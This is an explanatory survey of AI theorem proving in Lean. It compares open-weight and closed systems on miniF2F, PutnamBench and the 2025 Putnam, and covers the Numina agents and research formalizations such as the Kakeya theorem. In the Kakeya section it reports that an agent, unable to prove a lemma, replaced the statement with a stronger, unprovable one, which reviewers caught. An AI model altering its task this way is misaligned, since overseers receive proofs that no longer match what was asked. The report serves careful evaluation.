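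For comparison, ByteDance's closed system *Seed-Prover* (2025) writes a proof as a set of lemmas, smaller theorems that it can store, repair and reuse. At its light setting, it makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times. The medium setting, which produced the benchmark scores, also attempts and revises hard lemmas separately in a similar way. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's closed, silver-level system from 2024, solved 56.1% of PutnamBench, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, which collects published results. The only PutnamBench result for Kimina-Prover is for the small 7B version, in Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*.

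| System, 2025 | Parameters | Weights | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview, April | 72B | Only 1.5B and 7B versions public | 68.9% @32; 80.7% @8192 | 10 @192 (7B version) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April | 671B | Public | 82.4% @32; 88.9% @8192 | 49 of 658 @1024 |
| Kimina-Prover, July | 72B | Public | 84.0% @32; 87.7% @1024 | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, July–August | 32B | Public | 88.1% @32; 92.2% @8192 | 86 of 644 @184, with revisions |
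| Seed-Prover, July | – | Closed | 99.6%, medium setting | 331 of 657, medium setting |
| AlphaProof | 3B | Closed | – | 56.1%, 500 chip-days per problem |

Kimina-Prover led miniF2F in April 2025 until DeepSeek-Prover-V2 overtook it later that month. In July, the new Kimina-Prover moved ahead of DeepSeek at pass@32, and Goedel-Prover-V2 soon overtook both. Seed-Prover had the highest score that month, solving 243 of 244 problems.

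PutnamBench separated the systems more clearly. Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, reported that the methods tested when it appeared in 2024 had together solved one of its 640 Lean problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 took the lead in April 2025 and Seed-Prover in July. In September a scaffold called Hilbert, which combined the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro with the open-weight Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 462 problems. Hilbert solved 88 with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini. By 22 December the closed Aleph Prover led with 637, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025).

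In 2025, open-weight provers were close behind closed ones on school problems but far behind on undergraduate problems. Some of the gap arose because Seed-Prover and AlphaProof used much more computing power per problem than the open provers did.

### PutnamBench in 2026

For its next system, the Princeton-led group built a scaffold around DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, instead of training a new prover (Chung, Cai and colleagues, *Goedel-Architect*, 2026). Numina also moved from trained provers to general agents in 2026 (Asher, Cao and colleagues, *Numina Fuse*, 2026).

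Goedel-Architect begins with a blueprint, a list of definitions and lemmas that records which lemmas depend on which. Separate provers then work on all the lemmas in parallel. If a prover fails, it reports whether the lemma looks false or just too hard, and the system rewrites the blueprint, keeping the lemmas it has already proved. The system solved 200 PutnamBench problems with its first blueprints, and up to 16 rounds of rewriting raised that to 508. Four runs that started from prose proofs, also written by DeepSeek models, reached 597. On miniF2F, the system solved 242 problems in a single run and the last two with prose proofs from the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

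Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested whether this much planning is necessary. Their scaffold, also called h1, was built at Meta and has no blueprint. The model edits one Lean file, sees the errors after every edit, and can search Lean's library. When the checker rejects a finished proof, a separate model call summarises what has worked so far, and the first model continues from there. With the same DeepSeek model, h1 solved 598 problems in one run, one more than Goedel-Architect's best. It also matched Goedel-Architect's 508 at almost the same cost. A simple loop did as well as the blueprint on this benchmark, provided it could keep going.

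Three systems had solved all 672 problems by the end of October 2026, and all three used closed models. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) dates the company's result to 25 August. Humanfia, another simple loop, used GPT-5.6 Sol, and h1 used GPT-5.5.

| System | Model | Weights | Solved of 672 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one run | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Public | 508 | $0.44 |
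| Goedel-Architect, four runs with prose proofs | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | Public | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1, one run | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Public | 598 | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect, July version | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mixed | 642 | $5.80 |
| h1, one run | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 670 | $9.17 |
| h1, with extra attempts at two problems | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 672 | $17.86 |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 672 | $44.50 |
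| Aleph Prover | Not public | Closed | 672 | $73.98 |

The two single h1 runs are the fairest comparison of open and closed models because only the model differs. GPT-5.5 solved 72 more problems than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it had to spend $5.28 per problem to solve its first 588, while V4 Flash solved 598 for about $1.08 per problem. V4 Flash, the open-weight model, was therefore cheaper up to nearly 90% of the benchmark. It is also the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, so its result may understate what open-weight models can do.

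The table lists costs in dollars because an attempt no longer means the same thing for every system. In 2025, pass@1 usually meant one written proof. One run of Goedel-Architect can include 16 rewrites of the blueprint, each followed by many proof attempts. In h1's tests, a single attempt took up to 95 hours of active work. The costs are also only roughly comparable, because Moalla and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's from its listed prices, and Logical Intelligence left out what it had spent on faulty problems before correcting them.

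### Errors, leaks and saturation

A Lean benchmark depends on accurate formal statements, and both collections contained errors. Numina found eight miniF2F problems that were unprovable as written and published corrected versions, which the DeepSeek and Goedel teams adopted. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) then reviewed the original benchmark in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They found 16 unprovable statements across its two halves, and more than half of the problems had formal versions that did not match the prose. Many mismatches made the problem easier, for example by adding a helpful assumption or including the answer a contestant would have had to find.

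Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 miniF2F statements and tested how well systems could prove problems given only in prose. On the original test set, Numina's translator followed by the 7B Kimina prover proved 60.2% of the problems, but only 35.2% when the team gave no credit for heavily simplified ones. The same system proved 58.6% on the corrected benchmark and 52.0% when the wording matched the original contests. The small DeepSeek and Goedel provers showed the same pattern. The errors therefore do little to distinguish the provers, but they make the usual miniF2F scores a poor estimate of how a system would do in a real contest.

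Translating a theorem into Lean is a separate skill from proving it. A model can write Lean code that compiles but proves the wrong theorem, such as a + b = a + b instead of a + b = b + a. Kim and colleagues asked models to write both a theorem and its proof, then checked whether later theorems in the same library still worked with the result. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's output compiled 74.6% of the time, but only 31.0% of its theorems passed this test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 80.3% and 38.9%.

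PutnamBench had similar faults. Logical Intelligence corrected 28 statements while trying to solve all 672 problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted every correction. At least one of h1's last two problems had also needed a correction. Scores from before and after these changes come from slightly different tests. The benchmark has also grown, from 640 problems in 2024 to 672.

The problems may also have been in the models' training data. The Kimina team removed training problems that shared long runs of text with miniF2F or came from the same contest papers, but this filtering could not affect Qwen2.5's earlier training. Tsoukalas and colleagues left Lean proofs out of PutnamBench to limit such leaks, though prose solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Chung and colleagues therefore also tested Goedel-Architect on the 2026 US olympiad, which took place after all the models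 they used had been trained. Goedel-Architect proved three of the six problems, each with the help of a prose proof from Gemini. The olympiad is harder than most of PutnamBench, so leakage is only one possible reason for the lower score.

Scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench are now close to the maximum. Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their tests for this reason and consider PutnamBench mainly a test of efficiency. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams, h1 solved 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The true gap is probably smaller, because a configuration error had switched off the summaries between DeepSeek's attempts. Even so, the result suggests that near-perfect PutnamBench scores hide differences between models. Epoch AI notes that ProofBench, another recent test at undergraduate and graduate level, ranks models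 on 100 private problems to guard against leaks.

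## Numina's agents on a new exam and on research mathematics

The December 2025 Putnam competition had twelve new problems, so it is a cleaner test than PutnamBench, whose older problems have solutions online. On 20 January 2026, Project Numina announced that its system Numina-Lean-Agent had proved all twelve in Lean. Numina had trained Kimina-Prover to write proofs, but it trained no model for the new system, which combines existing closed models with tools.

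### How Numina-Lean-Agent works

The scaffold is built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.5. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a general coding agent can replace a trained prover, and that users can improve the agent just by switching to a stronger model.

At each step the model chooses among several tools. One set connects it to Lean, shows which statements still need a proof and lets it try several tactics at the same point. LeanDex, a search engine that Numina built, finds theorems in Lean's libraries from a description in ordinary language. In the informal prover, Gemini 3 Pro drafts a proof in prose and checks it three times. If any check finds a fault, the draft goes back for revision, for up to 20 rounds. The main model can also query another language model for advice when it gets stuck.

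The agent solved eleven of the twelve problems with the informal prover and four without it, so most of its solutions depended on having a prose proof to translate. On problem B4, Liu and colleagues compared revising one proof after each criticism with writing a fresh proof every time. Revision led to a Lean proof within five rounds, while fresh attempts had not produced one after ten. This result comes from a single problem, but it is consistent with the success of check-and-repair loops on olympiad papers.

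The remaining problem, A5, is about patterns of rises and falls in orderings of the numbers 1 to n. The orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 both go up and then down, but only 1, 2, 3 goes up twice. The task is to find the patterns that fit the most orders, which are those that alternate between up and down. The agent repeatedly got stuck on the main lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the agent's working text had become too long for it to follow instructions well. A subagent, a separate session that dealt only with this lemma, proved it with a prose hint from GPT-5.2.

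### Is 12 out of 12 parity?

Liu and colleagues say the result matches that of the best closed system, AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom Math. ByteDance's closed prover solved eleven problems (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5*), and Harmonic's Aristotle solved ten. Google later solved all twelve with LEAP, a scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system keeps every plan for a proof in one graph. Proving all the lemmas in any one plan proves the theorem, and a lemma proved for one plan is available to the others.

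| System | Solved of 12 | Time on solved problems | Reported budget | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 12 | 45 hours | 105 million tokens | Closed |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 65 hours | About $1,800 | Closed |
| LEAP | 12 | 14 hours | Two runs, about 28 million tokens | Closed |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 36 hours | Up to 40 chip-days per problem | Closed |
| Aristotle | 10 | 20 hours | – | Closed |
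| Hilbert | 4 | – | Two runs of up to seven days | Mixed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 0 | – | 128 attempts per problem | Public |

Numina's total is made up of about $50 for each of ten problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. The paper calls these sums budgets, but its lead author, Junqi Liu (2026), says in the Lean forum discussion *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that the team calculated them after finishing the proofs, so they are better read as rough estimates of spending.

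The times are hard to compare because Numina's agent did one thing at a time, while ByteDance ran many searches in parallel. Using 40 chip-days within ByteDance's nine-hour limit would take more than 100 chips. Numina's agent spent 34 hours on problem A5 and 31 hours on the other eleven problems, which took AxiomProver 36 hours.

Small differences in the number of problems solved also mean little. When Kung and colleagues ran Aristotle again, it solved nine problems instead of ten. It no longer solved B5 and B6, but it did solve B4, which it had missed before.

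Timing is a bigger problem for the claim of parity. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four in the following days. Numina's agent started from formal statements written by ByteDance's team, so it must have run after the exam. Numina also had more than six weeks before its announcement to see where the agent failed and change it.

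Joseph Myers, one of the two markers of AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, asked on the forum whether people had chosen the subagents after watching earlier attempts. He wrote that this would look more like a collaboration between people and AI. Junqi Liu replied that the agent had decided by itself to split off the lemma. But the paper says that the model failed in several earlier experiments and that the team adopted subagents for this reason. It seems fair to say that people helped produce at least the A5 solution. The other eleven solutions don't depend on this change.

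The result is also only partly open. Patrick Massot, who develops tools for Lean, asked what "open source" meant for a system that relied on Claude, Gemini and GPT. Another participant answered that the licence normally covers only the code in the project's repository. Numina had matched AxiomProver, a closed system, with an open scaffold, but the scaffold relied on models that were also closed.

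The choice of model made a large difference to Numina's scaffold when Kung and colleagues tested it on the harder half of Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It solved 43.3% with Opus 4.5 as its main model and 23.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. LEAP solved 56.7% with the same Gemini model, so the scaffold matters too. However, Google's team, which built LEAP, also adapted Numina's scaffold to Gemini and may have tuned its own system more carefully.

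No one appears to have published a run of Numina-Lean-Agent on an open-weight model. Goedel-Prover-V2's score of zero is weak evidence of how such a run would go, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, also solved nothing in 128 attempts without a scaffold. PutnamBench provides better evidence. Its leaderboard, which Asher and colleagues consulted on 30 September 2026, includes perfect scores from systems using closed models, but also lists a system from the company NEAR AI that solved all 672 problems with the open-weight DeepSeek V4.

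### Formalizing a research paper

Numina also tried the agent on new mathematics. Weikun He, a mathematician on Numina's team, had co-written a November 2025 preprint on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which limit how large the integral of a product of functions can be, given the sizes of the separate functions. He and a Lean specialist worked with the agent on and off for less than two weeks and produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The two guided the agent by giving it hints and editing its blueprint, a plan like the ones Goedel-Architect makes. According to Junqi Liu, the agent wrote over 90% of the code.

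The agent had some trouble with details that ordinary mathematics leaves out. One proof failed completely because Lean treats real numbers and non-negative real numbers as different types, and the agent could not convert between them. The proof succeeded after the team changed the workflow to handle the conversion in advance.

In another case the agent worked out that a lemma was false in dimension zero and added the missing assumption. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage over earlier provers, which could only try to prove a statement or its negation. It is also a risk, because an agent that can correct a statement can just as easily turn it into a different one, and Lean does not check whether the new statement matches the original.

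### Fuse and the Kakeya theorem

This risk shaped Numina Fuse, a workspace that Numina developed between March and September 2026. A user sees the blueprint, the Lean code and the agents' actions together, and can interrupt at any time. One model, by default Claude Opus, divides up the work. Other agents write the formal statements, compare them with the source or prove lemmas. A person must approve each change before it enters the main version of a project.

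Numina used Fuse to formalize the three-dimensional Kakeya theorem. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. A ball of diameter one is an example, but some Kakeya sets have zero volume. The theorem is that every compact Kakeya set in three-dimensional space has Hausdorff dimension three, even if its volume is zero, so by this measure of size it is never as thin as a surface. The team followed a published proof by Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl.

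From May, people wrote and reviewed most of the definitions and main statements, and Fuse's agents proved them and shortened the proofs. One agent could not prove a lemma and replaced its statement with a stronger, unprovable one. A mathematician noticed the change during review. Asher and colleagues report three more errors that people found only later: a condition that nothing could satisfy, a statement stronger than its blueprint entry, and a claim about a quotient that was false as written.

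Impossible conditions are especially dangerous because they make a theorem easy to prove. Lean accepts this one:

```lean
theorem useless (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 := by
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is below zero, so the theorem never applies to anything, and its absurd conclusion creates no contradiction. One proposition in the Kakeya project had a similar flaw. Its Lean version required a family of tubes to have a convex hull exactly equal to a flat box, which is impossible, and an agent had proved the proposition under that condition. The reviewers missed the problem, but Claude Fable 5.1 found it during the last stage of the project. The team then repaired the statement, proved it again and checked that its conditions could hold.

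That last stage took place outside Fuse. From 26 August to 7 September, one researcher directed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 through Claude Code, with many agents working in parallel and another reviewing. The agents added about 592,000 lines. Asher and colleagues estimate that at most 288,000 of these were new, although they also describe 35% as copied, which would leave about 385,000. Even using the lower figure, daily output was more than twice that of a single Fuse session on another project. This comparison is weak evidence about Fuse's design, because the final stage used newer models and ran more agents at once.

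Numina's main theorem also assumed one difficult estimate from the published proof. A team from Nankai University and ByteDance had formalized this estimate independently, and combining the two formalizations gave a Kakeya theorem without extra assumptions. The finished library has about 650,000 lines, and a program confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Anyone can inspect the Kakeya code, and Numina has released a desktop version of Fuse. But one person directing closed models produced the largest burst of work, and Numina's own tool was no longer the best way to use those models. Asher and colleagues now consider a separately maintained blueprint a bottleneck. They still want people to review definitions and main statements, which is sensible given the errors above. An engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need about two months to finish the library.

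### A direct comparison of provers

Numina's best evidence on open-weight models comes from a smaller experiment with Fuse. Proving lemmas was the most expensive part of its work, so Asher and colleagues gave seven models the same 52 lemmas from four completed projects, including a proof of the finite Ramsey theorem. Each model had one attempt per lemma, with the same tools and a limit of 80 turns and 30 minutes. The costs include failed attempts.

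| Model | Weights | Solved of 52 | Hard lemmas solved of 13 | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | Closed | 52 | 13 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 51 | 12 | $0.42 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | Closed | 51 | 12 | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 49 | 12 | $0.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Public | 49 | 11 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Public | 47 | 10 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public | 45 | 10 | $0.22 |

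The closed models solved 98% of their lemmas and the open-weight models 90%. Excluding six failures caused by network timeouts or an unresponsive provider, the open-weight figure is 94%. Price had little to do with openness. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was open-weight, but the second cheapest, Doubao Turbo, was closed and solved all its lemmas.

This is good evidence that open-weight models can prove routine lemmas inside a larger project. It can't be used to rank the models, because all seven scored close to the maximum and each had only one attempt. The lemmas also came with correct statements and all the earlier results proved. Fuse used Claude by default for the harder jobs of planning a formalization and choosing its definitions. The agents could also have accessed the original proofs on disk, though the only exact matches were one to three lines long.

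### Finding new proofs

The Brascamp–Lieb and Kakeya projects both began with an argument that mathematicians had already found, so the main ideas were in place, though formalizing such an argument can still take a lot of work. Closed systems have since formalized existing proofs on a much larger scale. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, and Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages.

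AlphaProof Nexus, the successor to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, works on open problems, which have no existing proof to translate. It proved or disproved nine of 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. Gemini models write and rank incomplete proofs, and the older AlphaProof tries to fill individual gaps in them.

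The nine Erdős results are less impressive than they seem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which were clearly settled. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, notes that many of those AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. LEAP later proved all nine statements too, but Google tested it only on the ones that Nexus had already solved.

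General-purpose models soon overtook Nexus on the integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, with a few simple tools and up to $50 per conjecture, settled 147 of the same 492. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, and nobody has checked all of the formal statements.

For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a good journal. On a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the four other models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

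One of the five dates from 1931. In the set {3, 5, 6, 7}, every subset has a different sum, and the largest number is smaller than in the more obvious set {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any set of n numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved in Lean that no fixed fraction works.

OpenAI released far more results in October 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model, from about 4,000 attempted problems. About a third of the results had formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen, which is a good reason to formalize the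 results that lack formal proofs.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible estimate of how the number of primes grows. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. As in the last two weeks of the Kakeya project, one person directed a closed model, but this time the work included discovering the argument as well as formalizing it.

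No open-weight system appears to have made a comparable discovery. Every major result from 2026 in Shurui Liu's history came from a closed model. The notes also describe several open-source research agents, including Pharos, which found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in 20 hours. But Pharos ran on GPT-6 Astra, so only its scaffold is open, as with Numina-Lean-Agent. The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models is unknown, because neither of the two controlled tests on open conjectures included an open-weight model.
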